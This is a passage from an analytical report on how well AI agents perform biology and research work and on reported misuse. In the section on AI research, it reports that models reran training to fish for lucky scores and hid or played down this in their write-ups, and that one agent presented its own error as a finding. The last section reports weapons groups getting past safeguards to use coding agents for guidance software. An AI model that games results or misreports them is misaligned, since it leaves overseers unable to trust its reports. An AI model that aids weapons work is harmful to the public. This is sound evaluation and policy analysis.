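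In the second part, agents had to operate two tools that the index had rated as priorities for attention. The tasks were deliberately small. An agent had to navigate the software, identify the information it needed and carry out a basic operation. The researchers ran each task with two different proteins. Most agents succeeded some of the time, but few did so every time, and reliability depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandled data or from mistakes in working without supervision.

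Lee and colleagues varied how much biology they put in the agents' instructions, to imitate users with more or less expertise. The extra detail helped with some tasks, but many models did worse with it on one task. The researchers think this is probably because the added information had nothing to do with the errors the agents were making. An expert's knowledge therefore doesn't always improve an agent's work, because the expert also has to know where the agent is going wrong.

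RAND's study was narrow, as its authors acknowledge. All of the work took place on computers, and nobody tested whether any output would function. The agents also did not have to produce many candidates, filter them or screen the survivors in a laboratory, as real design work involves. The study does suggest that agents can often get as far as a first working operation. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent failed even to install a protein-design program. A year later, the main problem in RAND's study was reliability. The tools and tasks differed, so this is only a loose sign of progress.

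### Where agents did worse

Agents do less well on other benchmarks. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues at the company LatchBio gave agents published experimental data on viruses, bacteria and toxins, and asked what the data showed. Each of the 111 tasks has a single answer that a program can check. The researchers ran 22 combinations of model and harness three times on each task. The best was Anthropic's Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, which passed 50.3% of the attempts it did not refuse. The average was 37.6%.

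Wang and colleagues picked these tasks partly because they had seen agents fail at similar ones, so the 50% score is weak evidence of how often agents succeed at ordinary analysis. The errors are more informative than the total. In one task, agents had to decide whether a new variant of the COVID-19 virus escaped an antibody treatment so well that the developers should drop it. Two kinds of measurement disagreed, and the right decision was to wait for another experiment. Opus 5 rejected the treatment in all eight of its attempts, often after naming the missing experiment. Only GPT-5.6 Luna usually chose to wait, in five of its six attempts, although its overall scores were the lowest.

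In another task, some measurements were more than a hundred times noisier than others. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared each measurement with its own margin of error and passed every time. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna applied one cut-off to all the measurements, treated noise as a real effect and failed every time.

A run of the best configuration cost $1.34 on average, so a user could easily repeat a task. Repetition would help with occasional slips if the user could tell a right answer from a wrong one. It would not help with the antibody question, where the same model repeatedly made the same misjudgement, and this kind of failure does not produce an error message.

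The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a different weakness. The report covers models released up to October 2025 and includes a test of designing plasmids, the small circular pieces of DNA that biologists use for many kinds of genetic work. The agent must identify the right sequences, retrieve them from databases, put them together and save the result in the correct format. Models had become good at retrieval, even when the instructions did not say which sequences to look for or where. But they struggled to design a plasmid from beginning to end, failing, for example, to join the sequences in the right order.

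AISI's finding seems to conflict with the near-perfect scores for DNA design on ABC-Bench. The age of the models explains only part of the difference. Liu and colleagues included several models from 2026, but Claude Sonnet 4 came out within AISI's period and still scored 0.96 on ABC-Bench. The tasks also differed. ABC-Bench's agents received the target sequence and had to divide it up by known rules, while AISI's agents had to work out what the target should contain and then assemble it. AISI's finding is also a year old, and newer models may have overcome the problem.

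### How the design of a test changes the score

Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, argue that the meaning of such results depends on choices that testers often leave unstated, including how they design, run and score the test. All three of Paskov's co-authors also worked on RAND's tool study. The benchmarks published in the past year suggest how much these choices matter.

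The same model can score several points higher or lower depending on its tools. Wang and colleagues ran Opus 5 in three harnesses and got pass rates of 50%, 45% and 43%. The effect used to be larger in software engineering. AISI found that the best outside harnesses of late 2024 raised the success rate there by almost 40% compared with a minimal one. A test with a basic harness therefore shows the least a model can do, and AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the maximum.

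Time limits can affect the scores of both human experts and AI agents. ABC-Bench's experts had to stop after five hours, while the models ran at the highest reasoning setting their developers offered. Liu and colleagues suspect that the experts would have done better with early feedback, because some would have spent less time on research and more on checking. Wang and colleagues count an agent's run as incorrect if it times out, so a tighter limit could lower the pass rate of an agent that was on its way to the right answer.

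Refusals can matter more than either. Suppose an agent refuses 60 tasks out of 100 and gets 36 of the other 40 right. Its score is 90% if the testers leave refusals out and 36% if they count refusals as failures. It is 96% if they count refusals as correct, as OpenAI does for its upper limits.

ABC-Bench excludes refusals from its scores. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the DNA-design samples, so its perfect score covers only the minority that it attempted. On BioSecBench-Function, Opus 5 in Claude Code drops from 50.3% to 42.3% when refusals count as failures, and Grok 4.6 takes first place with 44.1%. Refusals should count as failures when measuring what an ordinary user would get, but there is reason to exclude them when estimating what a model could do without its safeguards. Even then, excluding them can mislead if the refused tasks were harder than the rest. Opus 4.8 scored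 100% on one group of tasks in one harness and 58% in another, because in the first it refused tasks that it attempted and failed in the second.

The choice of experts needs the closest scrutiny because people remember the claim "better than experts". For DNA design, Liu and colleagues report the experts' mean score, its standard error and each model's rank among the 12 experts, which is enough to work out the individual scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 and ranked above 11 experts, so one expert must also have had a perfect score. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 and ranked above only seven experts, while Qwen3.5 scored 0.76 and ranked above 11, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. These five experts' scores add up to 4.0, which is already enough to give all 12 a mean of 0.33, so the other seven must have scored about zero.

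Every model beat the median expert on this task, but the median expert scored about zero. Most biologists with doctorates can probably do routine DNA design. Liu and colleagues point out that they would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand, but here they had to write code. The researchers corrected simple slips such as bad indentation, but errors of logic still lowered the experts' scores. SecureBio also says that the models outpaced the experts most consistently at coding. The result shows that agents are better than most biologists at doing biology through code. Liu and colleagues recommend a comparison in which the experts use their normal tools, which would better measure how much an agent adds.

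RAND's study used language models to judge the agents' work on the two tools, after checking the models against validation sets. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing biological images, compared an AI judge with an expert cell biologist on the same work. The judge passed 27% of the items that the expert had failed, and failed 7% of those that the expert had passed. Since the expert passed about 73% of the items, these errors nearly cancelled out, and the judge's own pass rate comes to about 75%. They would not cancel out for a weak agent. If an agent met 20% of the requirements, a judge with the same error rates would report about 40% (0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.27). Automatic judges of this kind therefore overstate the scores of the weakest agents most. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls a benchmark result incomplete unless it comes with a measure of how far graders agree.

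Exact grading also has limits, because an agent can give a correct answer without doing any of the analysis. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deleted the data that a question depended on. Several agents noted that the data were missing, gave the expected answer from memory and received full credit. One of them called its answer a low-confidence extrapolation. When the researchers offered "the provided data are insufficient" as an option, the same model chose it. An agent that relies on memory in this way would have no answer to recall when given new data.

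### From separate tasks to a whole project

Liu and colleagues chose tasks that correspond to steps in a longer process. They suggest that a benchmark covering enough of these steps could be used to estimate whether a model would complete the whole process. Small error rates build up over many steps, and there are several other reasons to doubt that the scores can be combined so easily.

Much can go wrong between the steps of a project, because each step starts from whatever the last one produced, including any mistakes. Every ABC-Bench task instead starts from correct inputs that a tester has prepared. AISI's plasmid test is the clearest example of the problem. The models could find the pieces and still put them in the wrong order, so a benchmark that scored only retrieval would have recorded a success.

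Partial credit can also give an agent a decent score even if every run failed. Kimi K2.5's score of 0.75 for DNA design barely varied between runs, as we would expect if it met most of the criteria each time but kept missing the same one. If the design cannot work without meeting that criterion, the agent may never have produced a usable design. The share of runs that met every criterion would be a better guide to an agent's usefulness to a project than its average score.

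The most serious problem is that the tested steps don't fairly represent all the steps. Testers prefer tasks that a program can grade, which tend to be tasks that a program can also do. Liu and colleagues call this their most important limitation, since an agent can complete their tasks largely by writing code. SecureBio says the benchmark covers "a narrow slice" of the capabilities involved and leaves out many technical and logistical barriers. High scores on the coded steps are no evidence about the unscored ones, which include the physical work, at which most of Active Site's beginners failed, and much of the interpretation of messy results, at which BioSecBench-Function's agents often failed.

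However, an agent does not have to connect every step itself if a person can connect some of them. In the robot experiment, passing on error messages was enough to get a working program every time. AISI expects agents to shorten plasmid design from weeks to days, even though the models it tested could not finish the job alone. It also found that non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol for a dual-use procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet. Nobody in the study had to carry out the protocol, but this is a sizeable effect on the planning barrier, and a test of an agent working alone would miss it.

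The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), distinguishes tests of a model, of a complete system with its tools, of a set of safeguards, and of uplift, the change that AI makes to what people can do. Each kind of test supports different conclusions. ABC-Bench, RAND's study and BioSecBench-Function all test systems. None of them measures uplift, because no group of people attempted the tasks with an agent's help.

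*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that, across the published evidence, AI consistently gives large help with information and substantial help with design, but its effect across the full chain of steps is "low, uncertain, and non-monotonic". Non-monotonic means that newer models do not always help more than older ones. The estimate for the full chain rests on much less evidence than the other two, and some of that evidence comes from Anthropic's own trials with experts, which follow no common standard. The estimate may therefore be low partly because few people have measured the effect.

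SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that benchmarks are most useful for ruling out capabilities. If an agent with good tools and no refusals cannot complete a design on a computer, it cannot complete a project that depends on that design. AISI's plasmid result gave this kind of reassurance about 2025 models.

Higher scores are now removing that reassurance, as they did for question tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer show anything about what new models can do. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that specialists consider relevant to real risks. A more informative test would require a laboratory as well as a computer. It would give an agent a complete but harmless project, with no prepared inputs between the steps and with real experiments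 that can fail.

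## Research agents connected to laboratories

Since 2023, chemists and biologists have connected language models to real laboratories, mostly to speed up their own research. Their projects show how agents perform in physical experiments, which benchmarks on biology software do not test.

### From Coscientist to AI co-scientists

One of the first such systems was Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Nature* in 2023. They built it on GPT-4 and gave it web search, the manuals for its laboratory equipment, a place to run code, and control of a liquid-handling robot. They asked it to carry out two standard reactions for joining carbon compounds. Coscientist looked up suitable conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. When it got a command for the heating module wrong, it consulted the manual and corrected the program. People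 moved the plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

Both reactions were textbook chemistry, so the achievement was turning a short request into a working procedure. Later systems aimed at new results. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, which human scientists then test. Other agents do research that needs no laboratory, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys a number of them. Agent Laboratory links literature review, experiments and report writing, and lets people comment between stages. AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI, produces whole papers on machine learning. Its developers submitted three of these papers for blind review at a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

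Passing peer review is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes, although Sakana did disclose the two that did not pass.

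The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI co-scientists were increasingly able to support researchers and to rediscover recent findings. It also stressed that it is uncertain whether these abilities add much to real-world risk, because practical barriers to making an effective weapon remain. Rediscovery is a convenient test because the right answer is known. But it shows only that a system can reach a good hypothesis, since other researchers have already done the experiments that confirmed it.

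By 2026, AI companies were reporting their own laboratory results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, reports that the models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that designs attached to their intended targets in five cases. Most biologists use AI for more routine work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models, for tasks that include literature review, writing and coding, almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

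### Six rounds of protein production

The fullest public account of an agent directing laboratory work comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used GPT-5 to try to minimize the cost per gram of a standard fluorescent test protein. They made it by cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. The reaction needs DNA that encodes the protein, a lysate (the extracted contents of broken-up cells) and many cheaper ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

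GPT-5 began each round by designing plates of small reactions. A plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each to show how much the results varied by chance. A checking program then rejected any design that the laboratory could not physically run. Because some designs always failed this check, the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

Ginkgo's software turned the remaining designs into instructions for its robots, which measured out the ingredients, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and recorded how brightly each reaction glowed. Staff prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines. GPT-5 received the yields as numbers, analysed them, wrote its observations and ideas in a laboratory notebook, and designed the next round.

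In the first round, GPT-5 had no data and designed 7,502 mixtures from what it had learned in training. GPT-5 wrote in its notebook entries that supposedly identical reactions gave very different yields, with a spread of more than 40% of the average. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several that were forming solids or were hard to dispense accurately. The typical spread fell to 17%.

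With better data, GPT-5 found cheaper mixtures in the second round that yielded about as much protein as before. It also suggested so many ingredients that the laboratory did not stock that the researchers asked it to rank them, then bought those that were on sale. GPT-5 used the new ingredients sparingly in the third round, but costs fell further and yields rose.

Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved how they made the lysate. The researchers also gave GPT-5 web access, a computer with data-analysis software, much more detailed experimental data, and a preprint by Olsen and colleagues describing the best recipe then known. Costs and yields improved sharply. The last two rounds brought smaller gains.

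The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than Olsen's recipe at $698. The six rounds took six months in total, and the last three took two months. Smith and colleagues believe that testing tens of thousands of mixtures would have been impossible without the automated system.

### How much of the saving came from the model

The cost per gram depends on two things:

cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

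Olsen's recipe cost $1,676 per litre and yielded about 2.4 grams. The new recipe yielded 3.04 grams at $422 per gram, so a litre must have cost about $1,283. The mixture became 23% cheaper and the yield rose by 27%, and each change accounts for about half of the saving per gram.

Most of the saving per litre does not seem to have come from GPT-5's choices. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe, and the new recipe uses less of both, but the laboratory's standard method fixed those two amounts for every mixture. Using the published ingredient costs, I estimate that using less lysate and DNA accounts for roughly 80% of the saving per litre. GPT-5 found combinations of the cheaper ingredients that kept yields high, and staff helped by improving the lysate and changing the DNA.

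The jump in the fourth round is hard to explain for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) stresses that GPT-5 set the record within three rounds of getting a computer, a browser and the relevant papers. But the new DNA and lysate arrived at the same time, and no round changed only one thing. Smith and colleagues also took the $698 figure from Olsen's paper instead of running both recipes side by side. They measured the $422 figure in small tubes filled by hand. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the reaction, the same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein.

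GPT-5 showed some chemical judgement. Before it had seen the preprint, it identified one group of ingredients as a major cost and proposed cheaper substitutes, several of which had been critical to Olsen's savings. Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had fundamental design flaws that the checking program missed. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a required volume. In the other, a unit conversion error left every reaction with nothing but two sugars.

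The task suited an agent unusually well. The product glows, so a machine can measure each result, and the model only had to search among mixtures that the laboratory already knew how to make. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' procedures, a job the researchers deliberately did not give to GPT-5. When they tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in a standard laboratory test. OpenAI lists the need for experienced operators among the limitations. GPT-5 took over much of the planning of a long, repetitive search, but people and robots still carried out the experiments.

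### Information and the ability to act on it

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that debates about biosecurity often confuse providing information with being able to carry out scientific work. It describes current agents as increasingly good at organising structured work, planning over long periods and directing robots or software, but still struggling with hands-on laboratory work, ambiguous physical feedback and open-ended troubleshooting.

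On this view, agents therefore lower barriers most where someone has already built a structured setting for them to work in, which takes money and organisation. The paper recommends paying less attention to the general idea that language models enable bioterrorism, and more to particular combinations of actors and infrastructure. It singles out well-funded non-state groups and some threats to agriculture.

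The first round of the protein work is an example of ambiguous feedback. GPT-5 detected from the numbers that something was wrong, but a solution that has formed solids, an inaccurate dispenser and a real chemical effect can all look the same in a table of yields. People had to examine the solutions to find the cause. A beginner working alone would have no colleagues to do this and might not know to check the solutions.

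There is less evidence for the claim about who benefits. No one has published an experiment comparing how groups with different amounts of money, equipment and experience perform with the same agent. The position paper's claim is a reasonable inference from what agents need in order to work, but the case of Aum Shinrikyo is a reason not to put too much weight on funding. The cult could have afforded robots, but an agent that received its scientists' false results would have planned the next experiments badly.

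### Whether automation replaces skill

Sandbrink had made the opposing case in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* in 2023. He expected language models to make laboratory robots easier to use by letting people instruct them in ordinary language. As the robots improved, people would do less of the work by hand and so would rely less on manual skill, which is one kind of tacit knowledge. He also expected agents to break projects into manageable pieces and operate specialised software. This could let a small group do large-scale science and avoid the difficulty of coordinating big teams in secret, which had limited the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes.

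In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative makes a similar forecast over a shorter period. It expects agents to work more closely with biological research tools within 6 to 18 months and to automate analysis that now requires specialists. Small teams might then achieve what once required large, well-funded laboratories. If so, the advantage that the ICML paper attributes to rich groups would shrink.

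Sandbrink was right that a robot can remove the need for dexterity in particular steps. Nobody at Ginkgo had to measure out tens of thousands of tiny reactions, and in the runs by Liu and colleagues, a robot following a program written by a model joined DNA correctly without a skilled person handling it. In both cases, though, people had prepared the materials and arranged the equipment. Much of the skill had moved from the person running the experiment to the people who set up the laboratory.

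This move can still help an outsider, because once experts have automated a procedure, a customer can benefit from their skill without acquiring it. The protein paper has 52 authors, 46 of them from Ginkgo, but that number is a better guide to how many people it took to build the first system of this kind than to how many are needed to use a finished one. Outsourcing the work also exposes it to a third party, since a commercial laboratory can check its customers and their orders.

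Sandbrink's second claim, that agents will replace much of a large team, has less evidence behind it. The Ginkgo project automated one procedure and repeated it many times. A project with many different procedures needs people or machines that can handle each one and move the results from one to the next. How quickly hands-on skill becomes less important will depend largely on how many procedures laboratories can automate reliably. A better language model speeds up only part of the work of automating them.

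### When there is no number to improve

The protein project had a fixed goal and a clear measure of success. Much research has neither, so someone has to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle the question and when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues tested how well AI agents make such decisions, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

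Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the original researchers. But they tested the ideas on small, handmade or artificial datasets, found no effect and presented these weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

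The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and left the underlying research much as it was. An error counts as self-corrected only if the agent both catches and fixes it.

Two papers are a tiny sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, but three failed attempts are as weak a guide to reliability as the three successful runs on the laboratory robot. The low scores are stronger evidence than the number of failed attempts, because neither paper came close to acceptance. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents also broke plain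 rules, such as the length limit.

Owen and Bye (2026) used a stricter measure in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Their research group, Epoch AI, asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised processors. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

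Both models then reported inflated results, which they got by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their working notes showed that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own out. Newer models that had learned the human technique from their training data still failed to match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

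Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own everyday work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

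A month later, the newer Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, according to Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models in that round met the full standard for an employee on any task. The two leading models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so their 17-point gap on real work is another reason not to read too much into benchmarks.

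### What this means for work in biology

Nearly all of this evidence on open-ended research comes from computing, where agents can run experiments without physical work and often see the results within hours. If they still fail to abandon a bad approach, the slower and noisier feedback in a laboratory is unlikely to make them better at it. Opus 5 made a similar mistake in the biology benchmarks when it identified a missing experiment and then made the decision without it. This evidence gives some support to the ICML paper's claim about open-ended troubleshooting, though only a laboratory test could confirm it.

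The same results are much less reassuring about work that specialists already know how to do. Kirgis and colleagues and Owen and Bye asked agents for something new, so their tests are more relevant to raising the ceiling than to raising the floor. Repeating established science takes little originality, and for that work the more important finding may be that the agents could do all the engineering unaided. However, this was software engineering, and the ability does not carry over to physical work.

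The agents in these tests also worked alone. A person who checked in each day might have told them to use better data or to spend the rest of their budget. Experienced researchers are better at spotting such problems, so even if everyone had the same model, organised groups with trained staff would have the advantage the ICML paper predicts.

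## Misuse reported by AI companies and governments

Trials and benchmarks measure what people and agents can do under test conditions. For evidence of what people have tried to do in practice, researchers rely largely on governments and on AI companies, which can examine their users' conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas include biology and conventional (non-WMD) weapons.

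Before Anthropic published its cases, public evidence of possible AI misuse for biological weapons had come from academics, governments, international organisations and journalists. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company of any kind had published such evidence about its own platform. It chose cases that were notable or new and warned that they were not typical, so they cannot be used to estimate how common any kind of misuse is.

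### Five cases from biology

The users in the five biological cases were working scientists doing dual-use research, which could lead to a medicine or vaccine but could also help someone cause harm. Four of the projects had some link to a state, through their funding, a national programme or the institution involved. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. As a result, outsiders cannot check its reading of the cases.

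Anthropic was concerned partly because users had hidden their location or the purpose of their work. Hiding a location is weak evidence of bad intent, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries and scientists there must hide where they are to use it. Hiding the purpose of the work is harder to explain innocently. One researcher told Claude to keep parts of official progress reports vague, which had nothing to do with regional restrictions.

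A scientist with good intentions may unknowingly work for a harmful programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The company also argues that users who openly say they want to do harm are probably not very sophisticated, because capable users can make their requests look beneficial.

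Claude's help ranged from organising documents to planning studies and analysing data. One user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Another exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models over several weeks, and the company judged their help limited and mostly clerical. These are investigators' estimates, made without a comparison group. A scientist who can run a research project can normally write the application for it, so the Opus 5 draft shows a large saving of time but not a new ability.

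Anthropic's safety classifiers did well in the areas they were built for. In one case they stopped every exchange about the original request, and in another they kept the researcher on the weaker models. But the operator of the service behind the first case returned within days of being banned, and Claude later helped to edit material from the same research. In the other three cases, the work went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these were specialists studying other things.

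The cases therefore bear more on how far AI extends what trained people can do than on how much it helps beginners. The people involved already had training, colleagues and, in several cases, access to laboratories, which is most of what Active Site's beginners lacked or had to borrow. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state actors of concern have significant dual-use programmes and routinely get round its controls to use Claude in them, but not as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

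Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Because the search covered state institutions, it was unlikely to find terrorist groups and doesn't show how many of them use Claude.

### A weapons cell in Yemen

The clearest example of agents doing the work of engineering staff is one of Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons. The company identified a cell in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket and two longer-range missiles. It does not name an organisation behind the cell or say whether the cell worked for a government, so it is unclear whether the cell was a non-state actor.

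The cell's members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. They ran several instances of Claude at once, assigning one to write the code, another to do research, and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all.

The review was a form of self-correction, and the reviewing instance may have been prone to the same errors as the instance it was checking, which is a common weakness of this method. Anthropic does not report how many mistakes the review caught.

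The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members went back to Claude to find out why. Claude did much of the planning and revising for the software, while people built the rocket, fired it and reported what happened. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, but says it had only a limited view of the overall programme.

Anthropic reports that in all four cases where people used Claude to develop weapons, they already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Agents filled a gap in an existing engineering effort rather than giving a rocket programme to people who had none. Guidance software also suits agents because engineers can test much of it in simulation before a flight. Biologists have no comparable simulator for a living system, so the rocket case is a poor guide to how far agents would get with biological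 work.

The Yemen case is more informative about organisation. A group that uses agents for its programming needs fewer trusted programmers, which eases the staffing problem that Ouagrham-Gormley found in secret programmes and fits Sandbrink's forecast about small groups. But the Yemen cell gave up some secrecy by using agents, because its work ran through the servers of an American company, which discovered it, banned the accounts and passed information to partners in government and industry.

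The bans did not undo all of the cell's work, because it had already built a set of simulation tools that runs offline without Claude. Such tools remain useful after an agent has helped write them, whereas a chatbot's advice is useful only to someone who can still apply it.

Another of Anthropic's cases more clearly involved people outside government. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude Code to write software for armed drones, tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. Anthropic assesses that the team was not a state entity, although its members claimed government funding, which the company could not verify. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work.

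Agents also helped with purchasing, which is part of the execution barrier. A user who claimed to be the procurement manager of a Moscow design bureau used Claude and agents that operate a web browser to do the paperwork for buying goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found this activity hard to detect because each request looked mundane. However, the agents did clerical work, and ordering commercial goods is a much smaller obstacle than obtaining the controlled materials for a nuclear or chemical weapon.

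AI agents did the most in cyber operations, which need little physical work. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, people chose the targets and AI carried out or coordinated the work.

### The missing case

None of Anthropic's cases shows a non-state group gaining a working chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon through AI. Most of the scientists in the biological cases had links to states, and the weapons in the other cases were conventional.

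Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack for an extremist cause. They allege that he used AI to help plan it, according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism. Most details of the case remain undisclosed. The allegation doesn't establish that AI made a difference, and nothing in the police account concerns WMD.

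Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in summer 2025 and early 2026. They told her that they had begun using AI years earlier. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) concludes that the group has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Because interviews like these don't depend on company records, they can reach users whom a company never identified. However, former members may remember imperfectly and may know only what their own unit did.

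If Boko Haram, one of the world's deadliest groups, has used AI for years, as her interviews indicate, then unfamiliarity with the technology is a poor explanation for the lack of a WMD case. The group may have no interest in such weapons, or it may have seen no realistic way to get them. The interviews show that a group can adopt AI widely without moving towards WMD, though a single group is weak evidence about others.

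Officials have also tested what a group might obtain from AI. In tests in spring 2026, US government investigators got four leading AI platforms to turn existing information into feasible plans for conventional attacks within hours, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

The lack of a public case is fairly good evidence that AI has not yet led to a mass-casualty attack with WMD, because an attack that killed thousands of people would be public knowledge even if AI's part in it was not. It is much weaker evidence that nobody is trying, because a group that had made progress but had not yet attacked could remain unknown.

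### What a company can detect

An AI company cannot observe someone who uses a competitor's model or runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Anthropic's own cases show how easily users can move work to where the company cannot see it. Besides the Yemen cell's offline tools, these cases include a China-based user who ran a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude.

Among its own users, a company knows only about the misuse it detects, and it publishes only some of that. The chance that a given attempt becomes public through one company's report is therefore a product of three shares:

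chance of a public report = share using that company's models × share detected × share published

Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the groups trying to acquire weapons of mass destruction use one company's models, and that the company detects 40% of those groups and publishes half of what it detects. The chance that it reports any given attempt is then 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 5%. If ten groups tried, the chance that it reported none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 58 attempts, that chance would still be 5%. If each attempt instead had a 50% chance of becoming public, a lack of reports would be surprising after only four or five attempts.

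Nobody knows the real shares, so the calculation cannot be used to estimate how many attempts there have been. It does show that one company reporting no attempts is weak evidence that there were none, unless its coverage is good. The calculation also assumes that every group is equally easy to detect, but Anthropic expects the capable groups, which matter most, to be better at appearing harmless.

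The lack of reports could also mean that there was nothing to find. Biological attacks have been so rare that nine months without a reported attempt would be normal whether or not AI had raised the risk. Even if such a low rate doubled, the change would take many years to show up in the number of cases.

The same selection can make misuse look worse than it is, because the most notable cases do not represent the typical user who breaks the rules. Readers who hear about a missile programme may assume that there are many more like it. Anthropic bans users in unsupported countries whatever they are working on, and it searched specifically for state institutions. Both practices would tend to make foreign, state-linked cases more prominent in its report.

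Case reports also cannot measure uplift as a trial can. Anthropic says it judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an operation, but no investigator can observe how the Yemen cell would have done without Claude. It might have hired a programmer, used another model or taken a year longer. The failed test does not show how much Claude helped, since rockets designed by large, experienced teams also fail.

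Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will appear to have more misuse than one that does neither. Anthropic is also not a neutral observer, because it uses its cases to argue for particular safeguards, including restricted access for vetted users. An independent review of the underlying records would make its interpretation more persuasive, though this is no reason to doubt that the events took place.

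The reports are still valuable because a company can sometimes see weapons work while it is happening, as Anthropic did when the Yemen cell came back to ask why its rocket had failed. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally reconstructed weapons programmes from public sources and recovered hardware.

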